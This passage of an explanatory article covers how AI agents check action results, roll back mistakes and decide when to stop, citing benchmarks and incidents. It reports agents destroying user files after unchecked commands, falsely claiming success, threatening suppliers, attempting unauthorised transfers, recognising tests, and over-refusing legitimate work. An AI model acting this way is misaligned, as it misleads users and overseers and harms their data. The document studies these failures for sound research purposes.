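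Mansoor and colleagues compared three policies in a separate run of the customer task with medium faults. An agent that retried without checking succeeded about 58 per cent of the time. One that checked first and retried only if the check returned "false" succeeded 72 per cent of the time, and one that checked but never retried succeeded 80 per cent of the time. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but most of the benefit evidently came from checking.

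### When the check itself is wrong

A check that is too lenient makes a partial success look complete. If it tests only whether the invoice has a row in the table, it passes a row with the wrong amount, and the agent moves on. Mansoor and colleagues therefore have the check also compare the invoice number and the amount. If a check is too strict or reads an outdated copy of the data, it returns "false" for an action that worked, and the agent retries the action needlessly.

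The check can also mistake someone else's work for the agent's. If the agent looks for any snapshot of the volume, it will find the one from 02:00 yesterday and conclude that today's command succeeded. It has to look for the identifier that the command returned. After a timeout it has no identifier, so it should put a unique label on the request before sending it. An engineer has to write this kind of check for each tool, because a description of the tool's inputs doesn't specify which effects the user cares about.

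The check also has to come after the action. A post on Google's developer forum, *Antigravity’s Python rewrite command emptied dozens of source files*, describes a coding agent that tried to edit about 54 files with one command. The command opened each file for writing, which empties it, before reading the text it was meant to edit. The agent had reported a successful build, but that build ran before the command, so it couldn't show what state the files were in afterwards. When the user tried the tool's "undo" function, nothing visible happened and no error appeared.

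### PLANEX

Confirming each effect once may not be enough, because a later step can depend on it after something else has reversed it. In 1972 Fikes and Nilsson, with Peter Hart, described PLANEX, a program that carried out STRIPS's plans on a robot. Before each step, PLANEX checked whether the rest of the plan still had its preconditions. If $P(a_i)$ is what step $i$ needs and $A(a_i)$ is what it adds, the facts that must hold before step $i$ are

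$$K_i = P(a_i) \cup \big(K_{i+1} \setminus A(a_i)\big),$$

starting from the goal and working backwards. For the plan to detach the volume, back it up and delete it, this gives:

| Point in the plan | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Before detaching | The volume exists |
| Before the snapshot | The volume exists and is free |
| Before the deletion | The volume exists and is free, and the snapshot is complete |
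| At the end | The volume is gone, and the snapshot is complete |

A check of only the delete command's own requirements would pass even if there were no snapshot. PLANEX's list of conditions includes the snapshot because the goal requires it and the deletion doesn't create it.

PLANEX looked for the latest true row and continued from there. If the snapshot command had silently done nothing, the third row would be false but the second true, so PLANEX would take the snapshot again. If a colleague had already detached the volume, it would skip that step. If no row was true, the robot needed a new plan.

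PLANEX tested these rows against the robot's own model of the world, so a failed step would go unnoticed unless new sensor readings had corrected the model. An LLM agent that copied the method without taking new readings would have the same problem, because its log would still contain "success" for the failed step.

### The Gemini CLI file loss

In July 2025, Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, lost files belonging to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells Gupta's analysis. Gupta had asked the agent to rename a folder and move its contents into a new subfolder. The agent correctly noted that it couldn't rename the folder it was running in, and proposed to create a new folder and move the files there.

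The command to create the folder failed, but the agent went on as if it had worked. When a Windows user moves a file to a folder that doesn't exist, Windows renames the file instead. With three files and a folder called "new", the sequence looks like this:

| Command | What the agent expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Create folder "new" | An empty folder | Nothing |
| Move file A to "new" | A is in the folder | A is now a file called "new" |
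| Move file B to "new" | A and B are in the folder | B replaces A |
| Move file C to "new" | All three are in the folder | C replaces B |

Only the last file survived. According to Gupta, the agent never checked that the folder existed. Checking after the first move would still have prevented the loss, because that move only renamed a file. A move command that fails when the destination is missing would also have prevented it.

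This was a listed effect that didn't happen, the fourth failure in the proof about the persistence default. It is unclear from WinBuzzer's account whether the agent misread an error message or got no sign of trouble. As in the PocketOS case, the agent wrote a dramatic confession afterwards, which is weak evidence about the cause. Gupta's explanation is better evidence because it follows from the commands and how Windows handles them.

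### Deliveries that had not arrived

Some actions take days to complete, so the agent has to keep track of those still in progress. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine business. Each agent started with $500 and paid $2 a day. It ordered stock from suppliers by email, and the goods reached its storage a few days later. The agent then received an email confirming the delivery and could instruct a second agent to stock the machine.

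Runs usually collapsed after the agent saw the expected delivery date in the supplier's confirmation and assumed, on the morning of that date, that the goods had arrived. They could come later in the day, so trying to stock the machine produced an error. The agent could have waited for the second email, but it looked for other explanations. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime. In its worst run, o3-mini made the same mistake and then went about 1,300 messages without a working tool call.

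Claude 3.5 Haiku made the reverse error. It checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had taken the money and sent nothing, when it should have treated the delivery's status as unknown. It never checked again, and its emails threatened legal action with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered in one run after noticing that the delivery email was dated later than its failed attempt to stock the machine.

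These failures don't seem to come mainly from forgetting. Across the models, the day sales stopped correlated only weakly (0.17) with the day the model's memory filled up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had the highest average result ($2,218), often asked the second agent what it had done, while other models usually gave it a task and didn't follow up. Asking may have helped, but no experiment isolated its effect.

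All those models are now old. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version, lasts a simulated year and adds late deliveries, suppliers that go out of business, and better tools for notes and reminders. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 and $5,422 for Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000.

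A model that ends the year with $15,000 can't have given up after its first late delivery, so the best models have largely overcome that kind of collapse. But the balance depends heavily on how well the model negotiates prices, and it doesn't measure how often the model wrongly assumes that goods have arrived. Some later models still assumed success in milder ways. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Andon Labs on a run in which GPT-5.1 paid a supplier that turned out to have gone out of business.

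Newer models may also recognise the test. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth, recalled details of the benchmark's paper and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. A model that expects traps may check its deliveries more carefully in the simulation than it would in a real shop. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, requires agents to order stock in advance and pay for each visit to a machine. Four of five agents did worse on it than a simple rule-based program.

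### Reporting an outcome nobody observed

An agent can also see that a tool failed and still tell the user that the task is done. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie et al., 2026) tested this with 100 short tasks. In each task, the model received a user's request and a record of a failed tool call, such as a missing attachment, a crashed test run or outdated data, and then answered the user. Human annotators marked an answer as a false success if it claimed an outcome the model had no evidence for, such as "the tests pass" after the test program had crashed.

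Six models answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions. The first set called only for an accurate and helpful answer. The second also prohibited the model from claiming anything it hadn't observed. The third required separate fields for the status, the evidence for it, the limitation and the next action. The table shows the percentage of answers that falsely claimed success.

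| Model | Plain | Told not to overclaim | Four fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5 | 20.5 | 2.0 |
| All six | 22.8 | 9.3 | 0.8 |

The average of 22.8 per cent overstates how often this would happen in ordinary use, because four-fifths of the tasks put some pressure on the model. For Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Nemotron Super 3, the rate was 85 per cent when the user forced a choice between answers. Forced choices made up a fifth of the tasks, so they account for 17 of the 28.5 points in those three models' average. Most of the rest came from tasks in which the user wanted the failure hidden. The rate was close to zero for neutral requests and even for urgent ones. A model that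 picks "yes" because the user will accept only "yes" or "no" still makes an unsupported claim, but that is a different fault from not noticing that the tool failed.

Annotators judged 98.8 per cent of the answers with the four fields useful, compared with 74.9 per cent under the plain instructions. But every task contained a failure, so the test can't show whether the fields would also make a model flag successful actions as possible failures. Zhu and colleagues changed the wording and the format together, so it isn't clear which helped. They also don't report having a second annotator check the labels.

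For the volume, the four fields might record that the backup is unconfirmed, that the snapshot command timed out at 09:02, that a listing at 09:03 didn't include the snapshot, and that the agent will check again before deleting anything. If the agent writes "backup complete" instead, whoever reads the log next will mistake a false belief for something the agent observed.

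## Limiting the harm when a belief is wrong

Checks, guards and confirmations will all miss some wrong beliefs, so a designer also has to plan for when the agent is wrong.

### Failing safely

A system fails safely if, when it can't confirm that a precondition holds, it goes to a state that its designers chose in advance as tolerable. This is easy for the storage volume, because the agent can leave it alone and the company pays for another month of storage. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a design in which an action goes ahead only if every applicable check approves it, so a check that crashes blocks the action.

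Stopping isn't always safe. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's orders from an old database to a new one. It has paused new orders so that the data doesn't change, and it has copied 60 per cent of the records when it finds that it can't read the rest. If it stops there, the shop can't sell anything until somebody notices. The agent should instead discard the partial copy and resume taking orders in the old database.

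Once the new database has gone live, going back to the old one is no longer safe, because it would lose the orders that exist only in the new one. The agent should stay on the new database and repair what is missing. The designer therefore has to choose a safe state for each stage of the migration, and the agent has to know which stage it has reached. If it wrongly believes that the new database isn't live yet and goes back, it will destroy the new orders.

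### What the agent can take back

A retreat is possible only if the agent can undo what it has already done. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, divide actions into three classes:

| Class | Result of undoing | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The earlier state returns, with nothing left over | Ticking a box on an unsent form, typing a draft |
| Compensatable | A second action offsets the first, but traces remain | Sending a mistaken notice, then a cancellation |
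| Irreversible | Nothing restores the earlier state | Deleting an archive, settling a payment |

Whether an action is reversible, compensatable or irreversible can depend on the state, so an agent can misclassify it. If a retention rule keeps deleted volumes for a week, deleting a volume is reversible for that week. Without such a rule but with a complete snapshot, the deletion is compensatable, because the agent can build a new volume from the snapshot. If a colleague wrote to the volume after the snapshot, the deletion is irreversible for that data. An agent that still believes the snapshot is complete would classify the deletion as compensatable and could lose the new data.

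Yang and colleagues built TaskVM, a system that labels each step with its class and warns the user about steps it can't undo. It succeeded in four of the six trials that required restoring an earlier state. Two comparison agents using the same model, GPT-5.6, failed all of their restoration trials, but neither had a command for restoring anything. Over the whole benchmark, TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the simpler comparison agent.

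### Sagas

In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga, a way to run long database jobs without locking everything until the end. A saga splits the job into steps $T_1, \ldots, T_n$, each of which takes effect at once and has a compensating step $C_i$. If step $T_j$ fails, the system compensates for the earlier steps in reverse order:

$$T_1, \ldots, T_{j-1},\quad C_{j-1}, \ldots, C_1.$$

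For example, an agent might move a nightly sales report to a cheaper volume like this:

| Step | Action | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create a new volume and copy the data to it | Delete the new volume |
| 2 | Point the report at the new volume | Point the report at the old volume |
| 3 | Delete the old volume | None |

The deletion comes last because no later step can then fail and require the agent to undo it.

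The agent completes steps 1 and 2 in the afternoon, waits overnight to check that the report runs, and tries step 3 in the morning. AWS rejects the request because a colleague has attached the old volume. The saga points the report back at the old volume and then deletes the new one. If it deleted the new volume first, the report would briefly point at a volume that no longer exists.

But the report ran at 02:00 and wrote its figures to the new volume. When the agent planned the compensation, that volume held only a copy of the old one, so deleting it would have lost nothing. The agent's belief that the volume is safe to delete is now stale, and the compensation destroys those figures.

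Sagas are prone to this because other programs can use the result of each step before the whole job finishes. A compensation needs its own preconditions, in this case that nothing has written to the new volume since the copy. SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025), a system for groups of agents, records these preconditions alongside each compensation. The record helps only if the system reads the volume again before relying on the record.

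### Who supplies the undo step

In SagaLLM, the language model writes a plan, a person approves it, and the model then turns the plan into code, choosing a compensation for each action.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that repairs faults in cloud services. According to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), the system's undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken and can reverse them if a measure of severity shows that a repair has failed. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the field, reports that STRATUS had a success rate at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents on two benchmarks. That figure compares whole systems, so the improvement can't be attributed to the undo stack alone.

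In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) put the undo step in the framework, the software that runs the agent. RAC logs every tool call. When a call fails, ordinary code retries it if the fault looks temporary, then prompts a model for an alternative tool. If that fails too, the code works backwards through the log, undoing earlier calls. Developers can declare which tool reverses which, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight". If they haven't, RAC prompts a language model to identify the reversing tool, as it did in most of the tests.

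The table gives the number of successful runs out of three on tasks whose instructions didn't mention the possible failures. The first figure is for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the second for GPT-5.4.

| Task | Plain agent | Agent told to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines break down temporarily | 0 / 0 | 3 / 3 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 3 |
| Machines break down permanently | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 0 | 3 / 3 |
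| The third of three flight bookings always fails | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 |

RAC did best, but each cell had only three runs, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's code before they could test it. In one extra run without limits, the repaired SagaLLM replanned ten times and made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations. With GPT-5.4, a plain agent handled permanent breakdowns as well as RAC did, but no method passed the flight task, which required cancelling the first two bookings.

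If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this default because raising an error for every tool without an undo would block harmless ones, such as printing. But a rollback can then finish without an error even though an irreversible deletion has not been undone.

These systems also need a sign that something has gone wrong, but a deletion based on a stale belief usually produces none at the time. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) takes a different approach, validating each stage of the work and repeating any stage that fails. The validation checks for execution errors, shifts in the model's confidence and doubts the model raises on reflection, so a stale belief held confidently could still pass.

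Few researchers have worked on rollback. *Always-On Agents* found some form of it in 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, compared with 269 that deal with retrieving stored information. The 27 include works on correcting the agent's own records and compensating for a half-finished task, as well as on reversing an effect on the outside world. Restoring a deleted volume is an example of the last kind, which the survey describes as rarer still.

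### Limits that don't depend on the agent's beliefs

Other protections work even if neither the agent nor its software notices the mistake in time:

| Limit | What it costs | Wrong beliefs it doesn't help with |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Setting them up, and legitimate work they block | Those about things the agent may change |
| Delayed deletion | Storage during the delay | Those that nobody discovers in time, or that lead to something other than a deletion |
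| Separate backups | A second copy, and tests that it works | Those about data newer than the backup, or that lead to payments and messages |
| Human approval | A person's time, and a delay | Those that the approver shares |

In Tallam's design, an agent acting for others can do only what everyone in the chain of delegation may do, and each permission can expire. An agent with permissions only for the test environment could not delete a production volume, whatever it believed. A token this narrow would have prevented the PocketOS deletion. But it would not protect a test volume that somebody needs or, if the permission depends on labels, a production volume mislabelled "test".

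With **delayed deletion**, the system detaches the volume at once and erases it later, so people who need it find it missing while they can still get it back. The delay has to be long enough for them to notice. Suppose only a billing job uses the volume, once every 30 days. If the agent deletes the volume on a random day and the system keeps it for a week, the probability that the job runs in time to reveal the mistake is $7/30$, or about 23 per cent. With a 30-day delay, the job would always run in time, but the delay would cost as much as leaving the volume alone for a month.

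A backup is separate only if the agent's credentials can't delete it. The company also needs to test the backup, because until then it is only assuming that the backup works. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns agents that modify themselves, recommends testing rollback procedures and identifying irreversible effects in advance so that they get stricter controls.

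An approval request that reads "delete unused test volume?" shows a manager only what the agent believes, and the manager will probably approve it. Adding a fresh reading, its time and the volume's latest attachments gives the manager a chance to disagree. The state can change while the agent waits, so the system should check the preconditions again after the approval. It makes sense to keep approval for irreversible steps, because people supervise poorly when they mostly watch a system that is usually right.

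### Whether agents stop when they should

An agent that recognises a reason to stop doesn't need any of these protections. *AgentAbstain* tests whether models recognise such reasons, using 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks in simulated environments. One task in each pair contains a reason not to act, such as a missing detail, conflicting evidence or a tool failure. A model passes a pair only if it acts in one task and declines in the other, so a model that always acts or always refuses passes none. The table gives percentages of tasks or pairs for some of the 17 models.

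| Model | Acted when it should | Declined when it should | Both tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5 | 65.4 | 59.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5 | 79.0 | 59.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7 | 43.6 | 39.7 |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6 | 59.1 | 45.7 |

Some of these failures did no harm. In 17.8 per cent of the runs in which the agent should have declined, it took no action but did not say it was declining. In 2.6 per cent, it acted and then said it had not. Seven models that were asked to cancel and rebook a flight cancelled it before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another task, three models tried to transfer $5 million, and only the simulated account's low balance stopped them.

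In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74 per cent of failures on these tasks, the agent had received that reason in a tool result but went ahead anyway. The models were also no more careful when a task would change something. When they should have declined, they did so 58.5 per cent of the time in such tasks, compared with 61.8 per cent in tasks that only asked for information.

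The models date from mid-2026 or earlier, and each attempted every task once. Newer models may do better, but not necessarily. Successive Claude and Gemini models got better at declining, while successive GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at declining.

### Whether agents find another way

When one method fails, an agent can also look for another. In *Hell or High Water*, Wang, Hager and colleagues (2025) gave models 830 questions and a library of 4,450 functions. They disabled the function a model first tried, clearly told the model to use a different one, and ensured that another solution existed. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 71.4 per cent of the questions when everything worked and 41.1 per cent when it had to find another solution. GPT-4o fell from 60.5 to 38.4 per cent.

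The most common difficulty was finding the right function in a large library. When Qwen2.5 had only three functions to choose from, a function failure did little harm. Larger models scored higher overall, but their scores fell about as much as smaller models' scores when a function failed. When no solution existed, Llama 3.3 tended to give up early, while Qwen2.5 often kept trying until it ran out of turns.

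All these models are old, and there is little newer evidence. In the tests of RAC, GPT-5.4 coped with temporary breakdowns only when told to recover from failures, even though retrying would have been enough. At least some of the weakness of plain agents therefore comes from their instructions.

### The price of refusing too often

Refusals also have drawbacks, which benchmark scores may not show. RAC's tests included tau2-bench, a customer service simulation that sometimes counts handing a customer to a human as a success. On its telecom tasks, SagaLLM had a success rate of 100 per cent but fully completed only 2 per cent of runs. RAC completed 99 per cent, using about 1.8 times as many tokens.

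Kang and colleagues tested POLAR, a program that blocks an action unless it finds a good enough way to undo it. People first record which tools reverse which, and how much is lost each time. POLAR then looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the proposed action, scores the sequence by its weakest step, and blocks the action if the score is below 0.8 out of 1. It doesn't run the sequence, so a high score doesn't prove that recovery would work.

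On tau2-bench, POLAR raised the average score in 8 of 18 combinations of model and subject area. With the small model Qwen3-8B, the score on airline tasks rose from 0.35 to 0.46. With the stronger Qwen3.5-27B, it fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on airline tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on retail tasks. In retail, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, even though the customer may want one.

Even POLAR's gains may have little to do with reversibility. A version that blocked nearly every change to an airline booking helped Qwen3-8B about as much as the full version, so a weak agent may simply benefit from making fewer changes. The scores also measure task success, not how much harm POLAR prevented.

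How much refusal is worthwhile depends on how often an agent meets a task it should decline. Let $q$ be the share of such tasks, $H$ the cost of getting one wrong, and $R$ the cost of failing at a legitimate task. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were practically tied on *AgentAbstain*, but Gemini failed 9.5 per cent of the legitimate tasks and 34.6 per cent of the others, while Claude failed 23.5 and 21.0 per cent. Claude is therefore the better choice when

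$$q\,(0.346 - 0.210)\,H > (1-q)\,(0.235 - 0.095)\,R, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{H}{R} > 1.03\,\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

If an agent should decline half of all tasks, as in the benchmark, Claude is better once $H$ is slightly larger than $R$. If it should decline one in ten, $H$ has to be about 9 times $R$, and if one in a hundred, about 102 times. These ratios are only rough, because the failures on legitimate tasks include ordinary mistakes, and some failures on tasks it should have declined did no harm.

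Making mistakes easier to reverse lowers $H$, so the agent can refuse less often. Suppose wrongly deleting the volume would cost $5,000, which is above the earlier $1,620 threshold, so the agent should leave it alone. If the system keeps deleted volumes for a week and somebody always notices a mistake in that time, restoring the volume might cost only $50. The agent should then check the volume and delete it if the reading is "free". The extra week of storage adds about $2, which doesn't change the decision.
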